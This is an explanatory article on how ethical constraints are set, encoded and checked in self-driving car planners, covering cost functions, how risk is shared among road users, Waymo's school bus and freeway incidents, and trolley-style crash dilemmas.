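# Ethical constraints in self-driving cars: who sets them, how they are written into the planner and how they are checked

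## How a driving system chooses its path

A self-driving car drives on at least some roads with no human at the controls. Its *driving system* is the hardware and software that do the driving. Such cars are now an ordinary way to get around in a number of cities. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, has given more than 23 million rides and covered 240 million kilometres without a driver, according to *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026). Waymo, the American operator owned by Google's parent company, had covered more than 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026).

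Every mile a self-driving car travels puts a little risk on somebody, such as the passenger, a cyclist at the kerb or an oncoming driver. Ethical constraints limit how the software may distribute that risk among them. People disagree about what the limits should be and who may set them, but whoever sets them has to work with the *planner*, the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds.

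### The planning loop

A planner works in a loop, often ten times a second. First, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that identifies the objects around the car and estimates each one's position and speed. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the software also uses a detailed map of speed limits, junction layouts and traffic signals (Wessling, 2022, *How Zoox robotaxis make predictions while on the road*).

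The system next predicts how other road users will move. Zoox's software computed a range of possible paths for every nearby car, pedestrian and cyclist, with a probability for each path. It usually predicted about eight seconds ahead and updated the predictions every tenth of a second. The planner needs more than one path for each road user because it has to allow for different movements, such as a cyclist riding straight on or swerving round a drain.

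The planner then generates candidate *trajectories*, each of which is a path together with the car's speed at each point on it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich that samples many trajectories from the car's current position, using coordinates that run along the road and across it.

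The planner rules out most candidate trajectories early using *hard constraints*, which are conditions a trajectory must meet to be considered at all. The Munich planner sorts its candidates into four levels. At the bottom are trajectories that the car physically cannot drive, followed by those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a set maximum risk and, at the top, the valid ones. The planner considers only the highest level that contains any trajectories. The maximum risk is therefore a hard constraint only while at least one trajectory stays within it. If every trajectory exceeds it, the planner must still pick one, because a moving car will follow some path whatever the software does.

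A *soft constraint* is a condition that a trajectory may break, but with a penalty. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner built at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The planner's only hard constraints, which a trajectory may never break, are physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed. Avoiding a collision is a soft constraint with the highest penalty. If it were a hard constraint and a collision became unavoidable, the optimisation problem would have no solution and the software would produce no plan. The drawback of making it soft is that the planner's compliance with the safety rules settled slightly below 100 per cent in simulation.

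The planner then scores what is left with a *cost function*, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and takes the lowest. The review *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the usual ingredients: distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and the probability of a collision. A stripped-down version looks like this:

cost = *a* × risk + *b* × delay + *c* × discomfort

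The weights *a*, *b* and *c* determine how much of one goal the planner gives up for another. If *a* is large compared with *b*, the car loses a lot of time to avoid a small risk.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses an example from a Google patent. A self-driving car is behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent multiplies the magnitude of each bad outcome by its probability to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, so the penalty is 1. Losing the camera's present view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent, so the penalty is also 1. Goodall notes that the magnitudes are only examples. But any cost function of this form sets how much one outcome counts relative to another,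 and here hitting one pedestrian counts as much as losing the camera's view ten thousand times.

Finally, the car drives the first moment of the best trajectory, then plans again with new sensor data. The Torc planner plans three seconds of driving as 30 steps, carries out the first step and replans. Its median computing time is 28 milliseconds. The car never carries out most of each plan, because replanning after every step lets it respond when a cyclist does something unexpected.

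Replanning alone is not always quick enough. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing that the driver cannot see into. One kind of planner drives normally until the sensors detect someone, then switches to a fallback such as braking. Another kind prepares for both cases at once. It computes an opening stretch that suits either case, followed by one branch for an empty crossing and another for an occupied one, and delays the choice between them until it has to be made. It is difficult to decide how much caution to build in, because a car that prepares fully for every pedestrian who might be there will drive through town very slowly and delay its passengers.

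### Risk and harm

*Harm* here means the estimated severity of a person's injury in a collision, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible). A person's *risk* is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to them. If a manoeuvre has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a collision with a cyclist, and the harm to the cyclist would be 0.5, the cyclist's risk is 5 millionths.

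The probability comes mostly from the prediction step. Harm needs a separate model, which must be fast because the planner runs it for every candidate path. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted theirs to American crash records and measured harm as the chance of a serious injury. Their model uses the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle at which they collide and the part of the vehicle that is hit. They deliberately left out age and gender. The model has one curve for people inside vehicles and another for vulnerable road users, meaning people without a vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

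The central quantity in that model is how much each party's speed changes on impact, which depends on the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car collides with a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 94 per cent of the relative speed between them and the car's by about 6 per cent. The collision is equally probable for both, but it poses a large risk to the cyclist and a tiny one to the person in the car, even before allowing for the protection of the car's bodywork.

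Multiplying probability by harm also hides the difference between a more likely minor injury and a less likely severe one. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a graze with harm 0.01 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the worst possible injury, with harm 1, both come to 10 millionths. A planner that relies on this product alone treats the two risks alike, which is a moral choice.

### Planners that learn from data

The planners described so far are *explicit*, meaning that engineers write the constraints and the cost function and can read the weights directly. In a *learned* planner, a neural network maps sensor data to a path, or straight to the controls. The network learns to do this from examples of driving and from practice in simulation.

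Tesla has gone furthest in this direction. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI there, estimates in his talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that half a minute of camera footage and other data amounts to about two billion units of input, which one network reduces to the next steering command and the next acceleration. Tesla used to have separate modules and gave them up, in part because "codifying human values is really difficult". His example is a large puddle on a two-way road, which the car can drive through or go around in the oncoming lane. An explicit cost function needs penalties for splashing and for driving on the wrong side of the road, and the right penalties change with how far ahead the car can see. Elluswamy argues, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, that a network trained on human driving picks up human values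 along the way. That seems plausible for puddles. It is less reassuring for cyclists, because plenty of human drivers pass them too closely, so much depends on which driving goes into the training set.

Systems labelled "end-to-end" vary in design, but in all of them training tunes the parts together for the final driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many keep structured intermediate steps, such as maps of occupied space, and that some keep safety filters. Some also still generate candidate trajectories and score them. *MindDrive* (2025) divides the field into work on generating trajectories and work on selecting among them. In some of the selectors, a neural network does the scoring that hand-written rules used to do. These selectors still have a cost function in a sense, but it is learned, and people can't simply read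 it.

Among the main operators in 2026, learning is now at the centre, usually with something else around it:

| Operator | How it produces a path | What checks the path |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A learned model with a few large parts generates trajectories | A separate validation layer on board |
| Tesla | One network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration | Two copies of the network cross-check each other |
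| Zoox | Separate functions for perception, prediction, planning and control | An independent collision checker with its own perception |

The Waymo row follows Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The Tesla row follows Elluswamy's June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, given when Tesla was running driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas. The Zoox row comes from Zoox's published safety case (2026). Lucia reports that Baidu's chief architect for driving values virtual testing because it catches problems before "less-predictable end-to-end models" are deployed at scale. Nvidia, which supplies carmakers, runs a classical and a learned planner side by side, and an arbitration layer chooses between their trajectories, according to a Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

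The driving systems of Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve probably differ less than the companies' marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that all three train their networks end to end and disagree about how many modules to keep. Waymo keeps several partly because its engineers can then test each one separately, for instance by checking whether the sensing module found every object in a scene.

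The planner's design affects how an ethical criterion can be applied. In an explicit planner, engineers can look up the weight given to a cyclist's risk and change it. A learned planner has no line of code that sets this weight, so the criterion has to come in through the training data, the rewards in simulation or the layer that checks the result. Tesla can prompt its network to report road boundaries or explain a decision in words, which helps engineers find faults. But Elluswamy says that only the control commands matter in the car, so such an explanation is at best a clue to how the network weighs one person against another.

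### Dividing risk when no crash is near

Goodall argues that this weighing goes on in almost all driving, not only in the last second before a crash, because where the car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how far it stays behind the vehicle in front each carry some risk of a crash and affect who bears that risk.

Lane position is the clearest example of how a car's choice of path can shift risk between road users. Another patent that Goodall discusses describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To limit the total danger, the self-driving car moves away from the truck and towards the small car. The move has no visible effect on any given day, but over millions of miles, and without the drivers being asked, truck drivers have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more.

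Following distance also shifts risk between road users. Leaving extra room behind the vehicles that do the most damage in a collision is sensible for the passengers. But these tend to be heavy vehicles, so a larger share of the remaining crashes will involve small, cheap cars, whose owners may well be poorer. Speed shifts risk too. Slowing down beside parked cars protects a child who might step out, but makes the passengers' trip longer. Braking hard for the same child puts some risk on the passengers and on whoever is driving behind.

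Human drivers also make these choices, mostly without noticing and each in their own way. A fleet makes them the same way every time, so a slight bias in the software eventually causes injuries to one group of people.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested how much a planner could shift risk between its own car and other road users. They ran 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merges and highway driving. In one setting the planner counted only the risk to its own car, in another only the risk to other road users, and in a third the average of the two. Compared with counting only the car's own risk, averaging raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk per other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Counting only the risk to others did worst overall, because it raised the car's own risk so much. The simulated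 road users did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well those road users could foresee its movements, so the percentages will not apply directly to real streets. They do suggest that a planner has substantial room to choose how risk is shared, and that it can protect others without adding much risk for its passengers.

Overall safety figures can fail to show a shift of this kind. Zoox's main measure is the estimated number of miles per collision, per injury and per death, counting occupants, vulnerable road users and people in other vehicles together. It doesn't change if a planner moves some risk of injury from passengers to cyclists.

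### A car behind a cyclist

One example will serve from here on. All its numbers are invented, and no measurement lies behind them.

A self-driving car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Local law forbids crossing the line and sets no minimum distance for passing a cyclist. The planner has narrowed its options to three. WAIT means staying behind the cyclist until the road allows an easy pass, CLOSE PASS means overtaking at once inside the lane, and WIDE PASS means overtaking with part of the car over the line. Risks are given in millionths and cover only this manoeuvre.

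| Option | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Risk to oncoming driver | Gap to cyclist | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | no pass | none | 60 s |
| CLOSE PASS | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 m | none | none |
| WIDE PASS | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 m | 4 s | 2 s |

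## Telling an ethical fault from a legal or a safety fault

Anyone judging a driving system has to distinguish legal, safety and ethical faults, because a car can break traffic law without endangering anyone, or treat someone badly while driving legally and safely. A *legal fault* breaks a traffic rule. A *safety fault* raises the expected harm, summed over everyone, above the accepted level. An *ethical fault* treats someone unacceptably, for instance by exposing one person to nearly all the risk of a manoeuvre that benefits somebody else.

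These faults also need different fixes. A car that runs red lights needs a corrected rule, and a car that is too dangerous overall needs more caution. A car that squeezes past cyclists may only need to distribute roughly the same total risk differently among road users.

### Sorting a manoeuvre

A reviewer can sort a manoeuvre by answering four questions:

1. Was the driving system in control? If a person was driving, the manoeuvre is not evidence about the software.
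2. Did the manoeuvre break a traffic rule that applied at that place?
3. Did the total expected harm exceed the accepted level?
4. Did the manoeuvre wrong someone, whatever the answers on law and safety?

The last question matters most when a manoeuvre is both legal and safe, because no other check will find an ethical fault. It is also useful for illegal manoeuvres, because a car sometimes breaks a rule to benefit someone.

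The question about harm concerns the information the driving system could have had beforehand. A car can take a bad risk without hitting anything, or drive with all reasonable care and still hit someone. In January 2026 the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Which kind of fault the car committed, if any, depends on its speed, on what its sensors could detect and on how much caution a street beside a school calls for.

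At least four kinds of ethical fault can pass legal and safety checks. The simplest is concentrating risk on one person, which doesn't show up in a figure for total risk.

A car can also exploit other people's caution. Suppose it pushes into a gap at a merge because its software predicts that the driver behind will brake. The risk it calculates is low only because it counts on that driver to prevent a collision. A reviewer can test for this by recalculating the risk as if the driver did not react. If the result is much higher, the car was relying on the other driver's caution to keep the risk low.

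Intimidation is harder to measure. A car that follows three metres behind a cyclist may frighten them without touching them. The harm scale here covers only collision injuries, so it leaves out that fear.

Finally, a car can ignore an emergency, for example by driving past an injured person in the road. The risk figures leave out the danger to that person because it doesn't come from a collision with the car. Traffic law covers some emergencies, for example by requiring cars to give way to an ambulance, but not all.

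### The cyclist example, sorted

Suppose the accepted level for one manoeuvre is 12 millionths. The three options then sort as follows:

| Option | Traffic law | Total risk | Cyclist's share | Possible wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | Legal | 1.5 | 1 of 1.5 | None obvious |
| CLOSE PASS | Legal | 9 | 8 of 9 | The cyclist carries the risk of the passenger's hurry |
| WIDE PASS | Illegal | 10 | 2 of 10 | The oncoming driver carries a risk and gains nothing |

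All three are safe by this standard. A reviewer who checked only law and safety would approve the close pass, reject the wide one, and even find the close pass slightly safer.

The cyclist's share of the risk isn't enough to judge whether a pass is fair, because waiting also puts two thirds of the risk on the cyclist and nobody would call that unfair. The risk each pass adds to that of waiting also matters. The close pass adds 7.5 millionths, of which 7 fall on the cyclist, while the passenger saves a minute. The wide pass adds 8.5 millionths, of which 3.5 fall on the passenger, 1 on the cyclist and 4 on the oncoming driver. The wide pass adds less risk for the cyclist and more for the passenger, whose hurry is the reason for passing, but it also endangers an oncoming driver who is otherwise uninvolved.

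The close pass looks like an ethical fault, even though it is legal and within the safety limit, because the cyclists never agreed to the extra risk and get nothing for it. Over a million close passes by a fleet, the expected harm to cyclists equals eight of the worst possible injuries, compared with one if the cars had waited. The close pass can still be defended on the grounds that the expected harm from each one is small, at eight millionths of the worst possible injury, and that cyclists put up with such passes from human drivers every day.

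### How software checks traffic law

Software can do much of the checking for legal faults automatically. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys the methods. The most common is *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Researchers have translated German highway rules on following distance and overtaking into such formulas, and later did the same for rules on right of way and traffic lights at junctions. A program can then test whether a trajectory satisfies the formulas.

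In the cyclist example, the rule about the solid line becomes:

*always* (distance from the car's side to the line > 0)

WAIT and CLOSE PASS satisfy it, and WIDE PASS breaks it for four seconds.

A variant called signal temporal logic also measures by how much a trajectory keeps or breaks a rule, so it can distinguish a small breach from a large one. Local law in the example sets no minimum passing distance, but suppose it required 1.5 metres. The program would subtract 1.5 from the gap at each moment of the pass and keep the smallest result. CLOSE PASS, with its gap of 0.8 metres, would score −0.7, and WIDE PASS would score +0.1.

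The order of events matters for some rules. A driver who stops for a school bus must usually stay put while its signals are on:

*always* (stopped for a signalling bus → stays stopped *until* the signals end)

A cruder formula, which asked only whether the car stopped, would clear a car that stopped and then drove on past the children.

Traffic law is harder to check with software because legislators wrote it for people. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) translates the junction rules of Britain's Highway Code into a form that both people and software can read. Rules with the word "MUST" rest on statutes, and breaking one is an offence. Most of the others describe what a good driver does, in phrases such as "take extra care". Even a firm rule can be partly vague. At a stop sign, the driver must stop behind the line and then wait for a "safe gap". Software can check the stop,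 but it can check the gap only after someone decides how large a safe gap is.

A rule that requires a "sufficient" following distance doesn't give engineers the figure they need. They may take one from a formula such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and their choice partly determines how much risk the people in front have to accept. A check that looks purely legal can therefore include an ethical decision. A standard such as the "careful and competent driver" in British law leaves even more to judgment.

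Rules also have exceptions and can conflict. For example, a driver may have to cross a line to get round an obstacle. Some early systems therefore used deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, which can represent an obligation that a driver breaks with good reason. In Sartor and colleagues' simulation, monitoring programs log every potential violation, and separate validators then decide whether it is punishable or falls under an exception. This separation seems sensible for real fleets too, because a program that excuses violations as it finds them leaves no record of them to review.

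All of these checks depend on accurate information. Sartor and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are correct. If a car wrongly concludes that a school bus has its signals off, it can satisfy the formula for school buses and still break the law.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a well-documented legal fault. Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that displays its stop signals. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

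Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that Waymo deployed widely in September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, some cars calculated that they were in a school bus's way and moved off to clear it. In effect, a courtesy towards bus drivers took priority over a rule that protects children crossing the road. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

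Several bodies judged these incidents, each by its own standard. The Austin school district applied state and city law and documented 19 violations. In one of them, Claims Journal reports, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at student pickup and drop-off times, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it would. Waymo declined and said that its updated software did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

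The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends safety measures. Its report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and one more vehicle followed. No crash occurred.

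Comparison with human drivers is a weak defence of the Waymo car, because the five other vehicles that passed the bus that morning were breaking the law too. The Waymo car at least stopped first, and a self-driving fleet could well pass fewer buses than human drivers do. But the children who cross rely on traffic standing still, and they can't tell which vehicles are about to move. The error was partly human, though Waymo chose to build a system in which a single wrong answer from someone in another state could send the car past the bus.

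In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether Waymo's software fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix a year earlier. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

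Under the sorting procedure, the legal fault is clear, but the safety fault is less certain. Waymo accepts in the recall report that passing a stopped bus may be riskier than waiting, but this doesn't show whether the expected harm exceeded any particular limit. The strongest ethical complaint is probably about the months after the first recall. Pausing operations at school times would have somewhat inconvenienced Waymo and its passengers, but continuing put children at risk.

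### The California freeway ban

California's freeway ban on Waymo was a response to risk rather than injury. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

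The DMV's standard was "imminent hazard to public safety", and it cited the cars' repeated entry into zones where people were working. Waymo answered that its cars' encounters with construction zones had involved no injuries or collisions, which addressed the outcomes but not the risk the DMV had asked about.

Waymo's earlier incidents counted against it. Its cars drove into construction zones around Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and seven drove between lane closure cones in the San Francisco area on 18 May (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled its software in June. The DMV told KQED that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May ones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). On 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals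 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Whether any of this was an ethical fault depends on the cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed after the spring incidents, Waymo says some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone. That would be a fault of perception, with no weighing of the workers against the passengers. Waymo says cars may also have entered by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In that case the software ranked one danger above another and put the workers at risk, which is much closer to an ethical fault. It may still have been an oversight, since avoiding freeway hazards is a reasonable aim except when it sends the car through the cones. In the school bus recall, too, a reasonable rule took priority where it shouldn't have.

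California police can also cite the company that owns a driverless car for individual violations, under rules that the DMV approved in April 2026, as Zhou reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026). A background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) describes the new rules as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Citations apply only when a car breaks a rule, so they don't address a legal manoeuvre such as the close pass.

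### Fast driving profiles and a collision in London

A reviewer can apply the same questions to a setting before any incident happens. Tesla, for example, lets the person in the car choose a faster driving profile. If the profile takes the car over the speed limit, that is a legal fault. If it stays within the law but follows closely and pushes into gaps, the person who chose it saves time, while people nearby are frightened and bear some of the risk. Under a supervised system, a human remains responsible for the driving and answers for any violation, but the manufacturer still decided which profiles to offer.

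Whether the London crash counts against the software depends on who was driving. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo car left a queue of traffic on the Old Kent Road to turn right and hit an oncoming motorcycle. The motorcyclist could walk afterwards and declined an ambulance. O'Malley (2026) reports in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style ...* that, according to Waymo, one of its staff was driving manually, though many people on social media took a photograph of the scene as proof that driverless cars are dangerous. O'Malley understands that the software had driven the car along the road, and that the driver took over while it stood in traffic and then pulled out.

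If Waymo's account is right, the driving system committed no fault of any kind. Waymo said that local authorities were reviewing the collision. The vehicle's log should show when the driver took over, so investigators can use it to determine whether the driver or the system was in control.

### What fleet statistics can show

Crash statistics show more broadly whether the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

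Waymo has claimed a larger reduction for pedestrians. When it announced the school bus recall in December 2025, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92 per cent (Campus Safety, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*). This is good evidence that the overall improvement has not come from shifting risk onto pedestrians.

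An overall injury figure is not enough to establish this. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 60 inside vehicles and 40 on foot or on bicycles. A self-driving fleet that injures 18 people over the same mileage has cut injuries by 82 per cent. Those 18 might be 11 people in vehicles and 7 outside them, or 2 and 16. In the second case, people outside vehicles suffer eight ninths of the remaining injuries. They are still much better off than they were with human drivers, so their complaint is that they got a smaller share of the benefit.

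A small group can end up worse off. If cyclists made up only 5 of the original 100, their injuries could double to 10 and the overall figure would still be 82 per cent. Separate figures for each type of road user would show this, but every category contains smaller groups. A pedestrian average is a poor guide to how children at bus stops fare, and injuries to highway workers may hardly affect it.

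The statistics are also slow to reveal rare harms. In the invented cyclist example, suppose a fleet makes one close pass every 1,000 miles. Over 270 million miles it would make 270,000 of them, each adding 7 millionths to the cyclist's risk compared with waiting. The extra expected harm would be about 1.9, or roughly two of the worst possible injuries. That would be very hard to distinguish from bad luck in the crash record, although an engineer could find the policy in an afternoon by checking the planner's passing distances. Injury figures also exclude manoeuvres that injure nobody, so they could not have revealed the school bus problem or the freeway closures.

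Some people consider all this secondary to the large fall in injuries, which they see as the main ethical fact about self-driving cars. O'Malley's essay comes close to this view. O'Malley calls the safety record remarkably good and treats the London collision as another example of the danger of human drivers. O'Malley's claim that "nobody is dying or getting hurt" goes too far, given the child hurt in Santa Monica, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If Waymo's figures hold, each mile driven by one of its cars instead of a person prevents injuries on average. A review that delayed the cars for a year to perfect the division of risk might lead to far more injuries than an unfair division would.

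That is a strong argument for letting the cars drive, but a much weaker one for any particular way of driving, because the alternative there is the same car with different settings. A planner that passes cyclists closely and one that waits might both beat human drivers by around 80 per cent, so comparing them with humans doesn't help us choose between them. An average can also hide who bears the remaining risk, and that person may have a fair complaint if the operator could easily have reduced it.

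The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much harm or delay a fairer division of risk would cause. If it led to years of delay or many more injuries in total, the aggregate view would be hard to reject. But the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest that the added harm can be small, and changing how the planner weighs risks wouldn't need to keep any cars off the road.

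## Crash dilemmas and what they can show

To compare two settings of the same planner, a reviewer needs cases to run them on. The best-known cases in the ethics of self-driving cars are *crash dilemmas*, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and the choice decides whom. Critics think these dilemmas distract from ordinary driving, while defenders use them to find out which features of a manoeuvre matter morally.

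### The trolley problem

Crash dilemmas descend from the trolley problem, which the English philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where it will kill five workmen or steer onto another where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one man. Foot compared this with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. Most people think the judge must not do this, even though it would also result in one death instead of five.

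One traditional explanation of the difference is the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harms that a person foresees as a side effect but not harms that the person intends as a means. The judge's plan works only if the innocent man dies, whereas the driver's would still work if the lone workman jumped clear. Foot preferred the explanation that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody on either track, so he may kill fewer, but the judge may not kill one person to help five others.

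The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he was allowed to turn the trolley. She also imagined someone pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, which seemed clearly wrong. In a study cited by Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, about 90 per cent of people accepted turning the switch and about 10 per cent accepted the push. Decades later Thomson changed her mind about the bystander, arguing that someone who wouldn't give up their own life for the five must not make a stranger do it.

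Philosophers used trolley cases in pairs. They kept the number of deaths the same, changed one other feature and checked whether the moral judgment changed. They did not intend the cases as instructions for operating real trams.

### Driving versions

Jason Millar's tunnel problem of 2014 applied the dilemma to a self-driving car. The car is carrying one passenger towards a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. It can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. In an online poll, 64 per cent of respondents said the car should go straight on and 36 per cent said it should swerve. When asked who should decide, only 12 per cent of respondents chose the car's designers.

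Patrick Lin described a car that will kill an eight-year-old girl if it swerves left, an 80-year-old grandmother if it swerves right, and both if it goes straight. Killing one person instead of two is a reason to swerve, but the only obvious difference between the two directions is the victim's age. The Moral Machine, an online survey, later collected about 40 million responses to dilemmas of this kind.

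In another case, which Goodall discusses, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A planner that minimises total harm will always hit the rider with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Many people would find it unfair to make someone a target for taking a precaution. This suggests that a planner should ignore some information even when using it would reduce the expected harm.

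### The case against building on dilemmas

The main objection to crash dilemmas is that they specify exactly what each option will do, which a planner never knows. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. In their own example, a heavy truck veers towards a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement and killing an elderly pedestrian. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, notes that Nyholm and Smids immediately restate the deaths as likely. In a real collision, a small change in angle or speed can greatly change the injury, and the pedestrian might leap out of the way or freeze.

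Dilemmas also tend to leave out how the people involved came to be in danger. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, expects that most real cases would begin with someone breaking the law, and doubts that it is right to weigh law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also relies on responsibility, concluding that a car shouldn't swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving would put others at risk, even assuming that it is right to turn the trolley in the trolley problem.

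It is also disputed whether such cases happen at all. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) argues that the assumptions behind them are in tension. If a car is going slowly enough to make a considered choice, it can usually stop, and if it is going too fast to stop, it probably doesn't have enough control to select whom it hits. Himmelreich would rather study mundane situations, such as how hard to brake before a crossing when a pedestrian may or may not step out. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that it is doubtful any driver or self-driving car will ever have to solve a trolley problem, and that the driving versions offer nothing new to ethical theory or useful for programming.

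Engineers often answer that the car should just brake. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's cars, as saying that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'", and backs this up with physics. A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which braking and steering have to share. As a rough model:

braking² + steering² ≤ grip²

A car that uses 60 per cent of its grip to steer therefore has at most 80 per cent left for braking. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 8 metres per second squared and is 10 metres from an obstacle. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the obstacle at about 21 km/h. If it swerves with 80 per cent of its braking and hits something else after the same distance, the impact is at about 29 km/h, with roughly twice the energy. A swerving car may also skid, and the planner has less information about what lies to the side than about what is straight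 ahead. Davnall concludes that braking in a straight line is always less risky when both paths end in a collision, at least if no other moving vehicle is involved.

Davnall's answer is convincing for most of the published dilemmas. It doesn't cover cases with several vehicles, which Davnall treats only briefly, or settle how fast the car should have been going beforehand.

Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported in August 2026 a more sweeping claim by David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo. He considers the driving trolley problem a myth, because a self-driving car should in theory never get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident. The French car site added "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"). A car could come close to this ideal only by preparing fully for everyone who might be hidden from its sensors. That takes up passengers' time,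 and deciding how much of it to spend is an ethical choice.

### What an unrealistic case can isolate

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that dilemmas would be useful even if no car ever faced one. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose particles have no size. No such gas exists, but the law is still a good guide to how pressure changes with temperature in many real gases. A dilemma can similarly remove everything except the feature someone wants to examine.

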